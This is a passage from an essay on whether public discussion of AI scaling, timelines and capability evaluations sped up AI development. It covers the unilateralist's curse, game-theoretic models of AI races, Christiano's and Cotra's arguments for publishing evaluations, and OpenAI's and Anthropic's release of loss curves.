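The commenter gave no evidence for these links, and the public record supports them only weakly. Cotra's comments on drafts of the scaling-laws paper show that the two groups were in contact, but not that one influenced the other's choice of subject. OpenAI had also built GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT nearly a year before Kaplan and colleagues published. Branwen names Sutskever as one of the few people who had long held an extreme belief in scaling, so OpenAI had its own source of conviction. Rationalist discussion may have strengthened that conviction, but nobody has shown by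 how much.

The charge can be extended from timelines to warnings about AI. One LessWrong commenter passed on an acquaintance's suggestion that, if Yudkowsky is right about the dangers, the field of AI safety may have done net harm because it helped spark OpenAI. If so, concern about AI was itself an attention hazard, and keeping quiet only about scaling would not have removed it.

A participant in the 2021 exchange gave a small example about methods from their own experience. In about 2014, they noticed that a song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so programs for altering images might do interesting things with music. The first paper they knew of that did something similar appeared in 2018. If they had published the idea in 2014, that paper might have appeared up to four years sooner. Publishing might also have made no difference, because the idea could have been poor or readers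 might not have acted on it. Owners of large music libraries also had little reason to do such research because they wanted to stay on good terms with producers.

Another participant doubted that anyone could give away a method for AGI, because they would need to know the path in great detail, which is implausible unless AGI is so close that others will soon find the path anyway. This is a fair reply to Vaniver's worry about X and Y. It is a weaker reply to the worry about disclosing a direction, because a laboratory could start scaling after reading one sentence and work out the details as it went.

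### Whether sooner is worse

People who wanted silence usually assumed that AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier, because safety researchers would have had less time. If that is true, it counts equally against all four kinds of disclosure. Models of AI races are relevant to the separate question of how an earlier date affects competition between developers.

One counterargument is that delaying scaling could create an overhang. If nobody scales up for years while chips get cheaper, the first developer to try may leap ahead suddenly. Scaling early would keep that unused capacity from building up, making progress more gradual and easier to respond to. On this view, a little acceleration now might make the later stages safer.

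Several LessWrong commenters reject this counterargument. They point out that demand for AI has sped up chip manufacturing and led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants to supply data centres. Early scaling has therefore added to the stock of hardware as well as using it. One commenter also doubts that an overhang would lead to catastrophe. That claim assumes a rival who will scale without caution if the careful developer does not scale. The growth of the chip industry is good evidence against the counterargument, though it became visible only after people had to decide whether to speak.

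### Weighing the loss against the gain

Nonlinear's summary includes a formula for the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk:

V = ΔI − ΔH

In this slightly simplified notation, ΔI is the increase in the chance of survival from better preparation, and ΔH is the increase in the chance of catastrophe from the wrong people learning something. For a statement that might speed up AI, ΔH is the chance that it changes a developer's mind, times the months of acceleration that follow, times the risk that each lost month adds.

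Suppose a researcher in 2020 is considering an essay arguing that scaling works. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the essay convinces a developer, AGI arrives six months sooner. Each lost month raises the chance of catastrophe by 1,000 in a million, so convincing a developer raises it by 6,000 in a million. Whether or not it convinces anyone, the essay helps safety researchers choose better projects, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 in a million.

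| Chance that the essay converts a developer | Risk added, per million | Risk removed, per million | Net change in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 30 | −24 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% | 300 | 30 | +270 |

A careful person could have believed any of these chances in 2020, and the right decision changes from publishing to silence between the first row and the last. The other inputs matter too. If a conversion brought AGI forward by one month instead of six, the researcher should publish unless the chance of converting someone was above 3%. But the chance of changing a developer's mind probably varies most between kinds of disclosure. It is close to zero for one more predicted date on a forum, but might be many times higher for a new measurement of how performance rises with computing power.

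The half-convinced commenter of 2021 estimated that the benefits of public discussion had outweighed the harm. They added that it would not be crazy for someone else to conclude the opposite, and that people should think hard about the trade-off.

In 2019 a commenter replying to Vaniver argued that the more likely a person's ideas about AGI are to be wrong, the less harm there is in sharing them, and that most predictions about the future are wrong. Vaniver mostly agreed. In 2021 another participant observed that high stakes are a reason both to be careful about sharing an idea and to find out whether it is correct. If combining X and Y would produce a dangerous AGI, it is important not to tell the wrong people, but it is also important to check the idea, because if it fails there may be another five years to prepare.

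### The unilateralist's curse

Many people can have the same information, and each may make this calculation and get a different answer. The information becomes public if even one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that in such a situation the group will act too often even if every member is unselfish and unbiased.

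In their model, *N* people each estimate the value *V* of some action, and each estimate is *V* plus a random error. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose that *V* is negative, so that nobody should act. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly arrives at a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If *V* = −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten, about 82%. The cause is the same as in an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

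Bostrom and colleagues give two cases from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

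Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. When the true value is equally likely to be good or bad and varies about as much as the errors in their estimates, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They can also hold a vote among everyone who could act, or imagine how such a vote would go. Comparing notes also helps, but if the action is disclosing a secret, comparing notes may already spread it.

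This is a sound reason for someone with a new method to consult a few trusted people before publishing, since publication can't be undone. It applies less well to claims about dates and directions. By 2020 many people had already said that scaling would work, so it was no longer a secret that one person could reveal. The model also assumes that people err independently. Rationalists who read the same blogs and talked to the same friends probably made similar errors, so adding more people raises the danger by less than the formula implies.

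The curse can also work in reverse, because if a group publishes only when every member agrees, one excessively worried member can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that, under their principle of conformity, Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that their principle makes things worse in a group that already leans against acting alone. The former MIRI researcher's account of being discouraged from writing about timelines suggests that parts of the rationalist community did lean that way, and MIRI had made its research private by default in 2018.

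### Whether any one idea matters that much

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts that some information is hazardous but thinks AI safety researchers have kept far too much to themselves. He believes their secrecy rests on a false picture of science in which a lone genius solves the problem. Outstanding people contribute much more than average ones, but progress in almost every field comes from many people building on one another's work. If knowledge of new advances had stayed with the people who were experts in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, he argues, almost everyone who has improved machine learning since then would have been shut out, and progress would have been immeasurably slower.

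Millidge's example is a good argument that secrecy would cripple safety research. But for someone who wants to slow AI down, it supports secrecy. If closing off machine learning in 2012 would have held the field back that much, then open publication in general speeds up AI. His account instead undermines the belief that one person's silence makes much difference when thousands of others are publishing.

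One critic replied that hard work is widely spread but that a few compact ideas generate most of it, and that small groups tend to find those ideas. Claude Shannon's theory of information was the favourite example in the discussion that followed. Some participants thought that nobody else had been close to it, while others thought that the spread of computers and encrypted messages would soon have led someone else to it. Scaling doesn't fit either view neatly. It was a very compact idea, but Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and others had arrived at versions of it, so no single person could have kept it secret. The willingness to spend money on it was scarce, and a few executives controlled that.

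A 2024 LessWrong post urged people to stop publishing ideas, insights or research about AI altogether, and to share them only in private with trusted researchers, or with nobody. Its author argued that far more people are trying to make AI more powerful than are trying to make it safe, so almost anything useful will help the first group more. To the objection that it is too late because the information is already public, the author replied that being public is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85% sailed, people should not help it to reach 87%. The author added that small harms count too, because the total risk is the sum of many small contributions.

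The post drew a long list of objections. One commenter argued that nobody can think about making AI safe without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people cannot do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy. The commenter also asked where to draw the line. A program that generates music will not end the world, but it draws money and attention to AI, and if that is enough to condemn it, perhaps Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should not have published either. Habryka defended part of the post, writing that research that makes AI more helpful in the short term also makes it more profitable, and that profit draws companies towards dangerous systems.

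Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected that ideas that really advance AI are much harder to come by than the post assumed. He argued that even someone who has one will struggle to convince others without a reputation for being right, because everyone in the field is promoting their own agenda. Researchers learn to ignore high-level ideas unless strong experimental evidence or a highly respected colleague backs them, so Gao considers knowing which ideas are correct to be the valuable part. Another researcher agreed and added that secrecy perpetuates itself, because people who are too frightened to test their insights keep overestimating them. The same researcher still advised anyone with a simple, experimentally confirmed trick for training models to think again before publishing it.

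Gao's point explains why the scaling hypothesis could be public for years without changing what most laboratories did. It also implies that a forum post saying only that scaling works revealed little compared with the experiments that showed it. OpenAI ran most of those experiments and published them itself.

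## Whether revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Published results like OpenAI's show rival developers what works and how strong a competitor is. Even if rivals learned nothing about how to build AI, they might take fewer precautions once they knew how close the competition was. Several researchers have modelled this danger mathematically. Most of their models concern how carefully developers work, which is a separate problem from AGI arriving sooner.

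### A race that the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main quantities:

- **Capability** (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety** (*s*) is how many precautions a team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
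- **Score** is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

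In one example, two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2. One team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 1.0, and their choices depend on what they know.

If neither team knows how capable either of them is, both take full precautions. If one cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins would now carry a 10% chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

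**Each team knows only its own capability.** In this example, a team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A strong team expects to win even with precautions, while a weak one has to take more risk to compete. The team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If each team knows its own capability and the other's, the weaker team is willing to drop all precautions to reach a score of 1.0, because it gets nothing from losing. The stronger team can match that score only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which lets it win but creates an 80% chance of disaster.

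Public information does not always make things worse. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, the weaker team could not catch up even without precautions. The leader, knowing this, would take full precautions and the risk would be zero. If it knew only its own capability, it would accept a 10% risk. Openness therefore helps when teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* average over all possible pairs of capabilities, and give these risks of disaster for two teams:

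| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities is a hazard in Bostrom's sense, since the teams would be better off without it. The bottom row shows an exception they noted. When enmity is low and skimping on precautions matters more than skill, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

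The table also shows that lowering enmity can reduce risk more than secrecy does. With a maximum capability of 2, halving enmity cuts the risk under full openness from 42% to 23%, whereas hiding rivals' capabilities cuts it only to 33%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study one way to lower enmity, a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledged half the prize to causes that every firm valued as much as winning, enmity would halve, but they would have to trust one another to keep the promise.

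### When luck also matters

The best score always wins in that model, so a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their model of two competing states, a state whose performance (capability minus safety) is ahead by *d* wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

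Here *m* is **decisiveness**, or how reliably the better performer wins. When *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. When *m* is 6, a side with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Suppose two equally capable rivals know they are equal, and enmity is 1. In the 2013 model, they take no precautions and disaster is certain. In the newer model, they take full precautions if *m* is 2 or less. When *m* is 2, a rival that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, which is not worth the added danger. If *m* is 4, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and if *m* is 20, they choose 0.1.

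Emery-Xu and his co-authors then averaged over all possible capabilities, with a maximum of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. **Public information was the most dangerous condition only when *m* was above about 6.** Below that, it was more dangerous for each state to know only its own capability. Luck makes rivals much more careful if they know they are closely matched, because cutting corners no longer makes a win likely. If capabilities are secret, states adjust much less, and those that know they are weak keep taking risks. Having states know nothing, even about themselves, was never more dangerous than having each know only its own capability.

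In this example, the harm from openness also does not keep growing as performance matters more in deciding who wins. If the better performer is certain to win, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

In a forum post about this work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is weak evidence that openness was harmless, since the laboratories might have invested more in safety if they had known less about one another. They also warned readers against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

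Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are also only suggestive. They use Sputnik as an example of public information intensifying a close race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, which showed the Americans that they had a close rival. The United States then gave its own delayed satellite programme a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later.

They use the missile race of the same years to show the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. But the United States went on to build most of its missiles after that, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so better information earlier might not have prevented the build-up.

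Both models so far assume that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, perhaps by testing an unfinished system. They called this "safety sharing", though it does not mean sharing safety research. If the two sides count equally, and the winner's safety is 0.8 and the loser's 0.4, overall safety is 0.6. This has two opposing effects:

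- Each side gets less benefit from its own precautions, so it is tempted to leave them to the other.
- Weaker states have more reason to be careful, because their choices matter even if they lose.

The temptation to shirk was stronger, so the risk rose as the loser's share grew, whatever the states knew about each other.

In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that openness about science, source code and possibly capability could make the competition so close that a developer could not win while using any safety method that caused delay. But he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial.

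### When rivals can respond to one another

In Armstrong's model of teams and Emery-Xu's model of states, each competitor chooses its precautions once. Real developers can watch one another and slow down together, but coordinating this is difficult if they cannot see what their rivals are doing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. But if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Both firms may then rationally race until disaster strikes. Faster detection removes that outcome if each firm trusts the other to be rational. If they are only moderately confident in each other's rationality, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder, because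 each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Each firm sees its rival's models only once they are deployed, so a firm can break an agreement to go slowly and build up a lead before anyone notices. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for a year, the firm that cheats gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress. When the danger is low, firms race even if the delay before models become visible is short. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain restraint even if the delay is long. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, so firms can benefit from committing to reveal what they have built before they release it.

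There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played companies in a two-player race. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose their earnings. Players saw each other's progress and previous choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when behind.

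This fits the worry that news of a rival's progress makes people careless. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the results did not support the two hypotheses they had planned to test. The link with falling behind was also statistically significant in only one of two versions of their full analysis. Because every player could see their rival's progress, the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

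### Discoveries and newcomers

None of this work directly settles whether rationalists should have kept quiet about scaling. The models deal with what competitors know about how capable each of them is, but the rationalists mostly worried about spreading the discovery that a method works. That discovery could change several parts of a race at once.

If a laboratory learns that larger networks reliably perform better, it can estimate what its money will buy. It then knows more about its own capability, and both the 2013 model and the one with luck found the race safest when laboratories lacked that knowledge. The race may also become more decisive, because the best-funded laboratory can be more confident of winning. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe a similar change in the making of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons.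 By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast how long the work would take, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

Scaling could also make a race safer. If money for computers matters much more than time saved by skipping precautions, the maximum capability μ is higher, and in the 2013 model a higher μ always lowers the risk. The models treat decisiveness and μ as fixed, so they do not show which effect would be larger. They give some reason to be cautious about announcing that scaling works, but do not make a clear case for silence.

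Concern about races gives less reason to withhold a timeline than to withhold a capability, because a forecaster who works for no developer reveals nobody's capability by publishing one. The forecast could still do harm by making developers think progress is more certain than it is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warned against such unfounded hype, but their example was excitement about large language models, and later progress has largely justified that excitement.

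The models also fix the number of competitors, so they leave out companies that join the race because of something they read. Under the 2013 formulas, though, with enmity 1, a maximum capability of 2 and all capabilities public, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 53%. The risk rises less, from 33% to 42%, when two existing teams learn each other's capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. This result assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed, but a newcomer convinced by an essay on scaling might also bring new money. They found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market.

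## The argument for open discussion

Models of AI races count only the competitors. An open discussion of AI also reaches safety researchers choosing what to work on, officials deciding what to regulate, and colleagues who could spot a mistake. The argument for openness depends mostly on them, and it has four premises:

1. People handle AI better when their beliefs about it are more accurate.
2. Public discussion corrects errors that private discussion would miss.
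3. The people who would use the information well do not already have it.
4. Whatever speed developers gain does less harm than the better-informed public does good.

The case for openness is strongest when developers know something about AI capabilities that everyone else doesn't. Staying silent makes no sense if developers already believe what a speaker would tell them, and speaking openly makes sense only if it tells other people something new.

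### Strategy and technical detail

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who later described being discouraged from publishing a forecast, wrote a LessWrong post accusing people who promoted short AI timelines of running a scam. In the comments, Taylor accepted that there are often good reasons to hide specific technical details of a dangerous technology, but thought it unwise to hide strategy from the small part of the public that would be interested in it. Strategy here includes questions such as when AGI might arrive and what people should do about it.

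Taylor reasoned that anyone who keeps strategy secret from the public must want the public to have better beliefs about it, worse beliefs, or the same beliefs it has now. Someone who wants better beliefs should discuss strategy openly and accept that a few discussions will do harm, because the good discussions will outweigh the harmful ones. Someone who wants worse beliefs owes the public a good argument, and without one the public has reason to suspect that they are acting against its interests. Taylor added that countries often spy on each other to clear up ignorance that can start needless arms races. Taylor accepted that good public arguments might someday favour closing some topics, but did not think that time had come.

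A commenter called dxu replied that this was only a presumption, which particular evidence could outweigh, and that it would sound just as sensible about almost any subject other than AI strategy. Suppose Alice, an AI researcher, thinks a topic is dangerous to discuss. She probably has specific reasons, but if explaining them would reveal the danger, she can't share the information or justify withholding it. Outsiders who distrust her will conclude that she is lying or fooling herself. dxu thought that this would punish honest people for what they knew, and that pressure to explain every secret might change what research they did. dxu was also an outsider, with no ties to MIRI or any similar organisation, but did not assume that secretive researchers were selfish.

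Taylor answered that Alice could nearly always say something. Alice could describe a historical or hypothetical case, or confide in someone both sides trusted. If she refused to do any of this, she might still be right, but Taylor thought that was so unlikely that Alice should accept the damage to her reputation.

Alice's predicament is believable when her reason is a new result that others could copy, but much less so when she would disclose only a date. Taylor's three options also treat the public's beliefs as a single unit, whereas a person might want the public to be better informed about AI in general but remain ignorant of one promising design.

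Vaniver, who had defended keeping the reasons for a short timeline private, doubted that anyone could neatly separate strategy from detail, because strategy implies details. An organisation that urges special care over biology reveals something about how dangerous it thinks biology is compared with other sciences. Vaniver's other example was the Soviet copy of the Space Shuttle. But the Soviets looked for a secret use because they found the official reason for the Shuttle unconvincing, and an honest reason might have saved them the money they spent copying it.

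Vaniver also found it awkward to explain in public why some discussions should be private. Someone who has five reasons but can safely mention only three will give listeners an incomplete picture that looks complete. It might mislead them less to say only that the balance of reasons is against talking. Asked why even the reasons for privacy should be private, Vaniver described a student who hopes to work for a government and expects it to look up old opinions. If the student announces a wish to hide their views on some subject, they admit that they have something to hide. The student can more safely say that keeping unpopular opinions private is a sensible norm, but only once enough other people have said so.

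### What poor public discussion costs

Another commenter in the same thread named four problems with having little good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and so to work on the wrong problems, if nobody outside their circle has checked their reasoning. They also waste effort, because each has to rebuild the arguments and work out whom to trust. Coordination is harder, since it often requires common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The field also loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

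Silence can keep people who agree from acting together, because their agreement is not common knowledge. Suppose ten researchers each privately expect AGI within a decade, and each would join an emergency project if the others did. If they all keep quiet, each may believe that the other nine expect AGI much later, and nobody proposes the project, even though all ten are right about AI. Confiding in one more trusted friend does not solve this, because the ten have to learn about one another's views.

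The commenter did not measure any of these downsides, and relied instead on an analogy to a decision made about twenty years earlier, over whether to publish the idea that an AI might improve its own design and quickly become powerful. Publishing could have encouraged researchers to build such an AI, but the commenter thought it had clearly been right, because otherwise there would have been far less safety research to protect. "Clearly" is too strong if, as some suspect, warnings about AI helped prompt the founding of OpenAI.

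LessWrong's moderators weighed these considerations in 2020, when they hesitated to promote *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a post by Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London. Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". He gave a direction, a timeframe and the companies best placed to act, so the post was about as hazardous as one without technical secrets could be.

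The moderator who promoted it anyway hoped that a good summary would create common knowledge among people worried about safety. The post had already spread on other sites, so not promoting it would have kept it from some of those people without making the companies any less informed.

No such models appeared in those months, and that October GPT-3 still had no rival near its size. This is mild evidence that the promotion did little harm, though nobody outside the companies knows what their managers read. The episode also shows a benefit of openness that the list of four drawbacks omits. Because Jones published the prediction, anyone can see that it was too early and adjust for that when reading the next one.

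### Christiano's case for publishing what models can do

By 2023 most people in AI had accepted that scaling worked. They were less sure what language models could do as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. A team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano ran, tested this. The team later became METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. At the team's request, Christiano explained in public why he thought it should share more of what it learned, including its tasks, its results and accounts of where agents failed. Some of this would inevitably show readers how to build slightly better agents.

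Christiano thought that underestimating AI was one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail. A company decides how well to guard a model against theft by asking how much harm a thief could do with it. If its staff believe that a model cannot tell a test from real use, they may trust the results of a test that the model recognized. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. When everyone can see what models do, a reckless policy is harder to defend by claiming that they can't do much.

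He agreed that the same information would attract money and give researchers ideas, but expected the effect to be modest for several reasons:

- The people most eager to build powerful AI were already running short of chips and trained staff, so adding more enthusiasts would not speed them up in proportion.
- People who work with language models every day already have a feel for their abilities, so published tests mostly inform everyone else.
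- Recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and had not depended on a detailed picture of what models could and couldn't do.
- Useful tricks tend to have several inventors. Within two months of GPT-3's release, different people had independently found that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He also thought that realistic gains in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. If they reduced it by 20%, acceleration would add back between 2% and 4%. These figures are one researcher's intuitions, but his conclusion would reverse only if acceleration were at least five times as harmful as he supposed, or understanding far less useful.

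He said that people who opposed sharing had mostly not stated their arguments explicitly. This made the debate lopsided, as one would expect if some opponents were in Alice's position.

One of several readers who raised objections thought the value of such testing depended on what users would have done anyway. In 2023 somebody built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. Testing something similar under controlled conditions before users try it is plainly useful, but an evaluator who builds a much better version than users would have built has created a new danger. The reader acknowledged that this is hard to judge because nobody knows in advance what users will try.

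Another worry was that laboratories might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, since it would show that they had the most capable model. The reader who raised this suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes models harder to compare.

Part of Christiano's argument was that it would not be so bad if his openness sped up agents, which he thought were a fairly safe kind of AI because they worked in steps people could read. Habryka disagreed because he expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by trial and error, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Developers have since come to rely heavily on such training, so that part of Christiano's case now looks weaker. But Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities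 was good overall, and another commenter pointed out that the case for understanding what models can do doesn't depend on any claim about agents.

### Asking whether to go ahead

Christiano accepted that a small group should not act against the consensus about a risk, but he believed that most safety researchers agreed with him. Within a few weeks, Cotra tested something close to that belief. She wanted Open Philanthropy to fund better tests of what language models could do in the real world. She expected the tests to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought they would do more good than harm, because they could persuade people that timelines were short, if they were, and let developers tie precautions to measured abilities. She asked other people first, to check that this wasn't a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group acts for everyone.

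Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. She tried to include academics, laboratory staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. Thirty replied, among them Bostrom, Christiano, Habryka and Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws. Asked whether the funding would be good or bad overall, they answered as follows:

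| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Initial reactions were more mixed, with 16 people liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Habryka leaned positive but would have opposed spending $5 million on training models to act in a variety of game environments. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought tests might give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when testing revealed something dangerous.

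Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. A greater weakness is that Cotra chose the 47 herself. One critic said that an independent party should have run the survey, since she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and the answers were not anonymous. Researchers who hoped for a grant had some reason to give answers she would like. Cotra did disclose that she was married to Christiano, and for that reason barred his centre's testing team from applying.

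Open Philanthropy went ahead with its requests for proposals in November 2023. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) presented the work as a way to build scientific understanding when some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at almost everything within decades and others thought its abilities were overstated. Projects to build more capable agents were out of scope, but Max Nadeau told applicants at a webinar that people who made a test would often put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models could do. Open Philanthropy was therefore accepting some acceleration of AI capabilities.

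Developers and evaluators did use the results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says several of the tests it funded have been used to check leading models before release. Nobody has measured how much the same tests sped up the models' development, so the survey offers only informed opinion about the trade-off.

### Secrets inside the laboratories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, applied the argument to the creation of AGI. In the group's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that secrecy would increase both the risk of people losing control of AGI and the risk of a few people gaining too much power through it. He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and thought there was a good chance that somebody would train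 one by 2030.

Kokotajlo once believed that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he came to think that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out about the milestones even if the American public did not. He noted that the Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wanted companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how the company was using its models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models.

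A commenter replied that these measures would leak a lot of useful information to other American companies, which were less likely than a foreign intelligence service to know it already. The measures would help rivals choose the right research, raise money, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones. Someone else answered that this explained why no company would open up alone, but not why a rule binding all of them would be bad. This person thought that people in the industry and their investors already knew roughly what was happening, while the rest of society could easily dismiss it as hype because nobody credible had confirmed it.

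The first commenter had some sympathy with that, but saw further complications. The commenter thought information should flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but a general rule requiring companies to share would also send it the other way. Companies might also invest less in discoveries they had to share, which would slow progress, though the commenter did not know how far to trust such reasoning. The commenter also saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety, because the public might care more about jobs or legal questions.

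Kokotajlo's change of mind answers only part of the worry about races, because the models of races concern precautions more than speed, and companies already developing AI as fast as they can may still have precautions to drop. *AI 2040*, a plan he later wrote with many co-authors, tries to deal with the race directly. According to Lawfare, the plan envisages the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. A LessWrong commenter objected that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a fundamentally more efficient way for machines to learn. If they did, openness might spread that method to everyone.

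### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their curves

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity going back to GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, although it might help competitors. Perplexity is another way to express the loss from the scaling laws, and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. A loss of 2.12 is a perplexity of about 8.

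In the passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on perplexity. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each step up would require safeguards first.

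Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released the company's own curve "in kind". Jared Kaplan, whose equations had made the case for scaling in 2020, was now Anthropic's chief science officer. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Laboratories could also game the measure, and one that had reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

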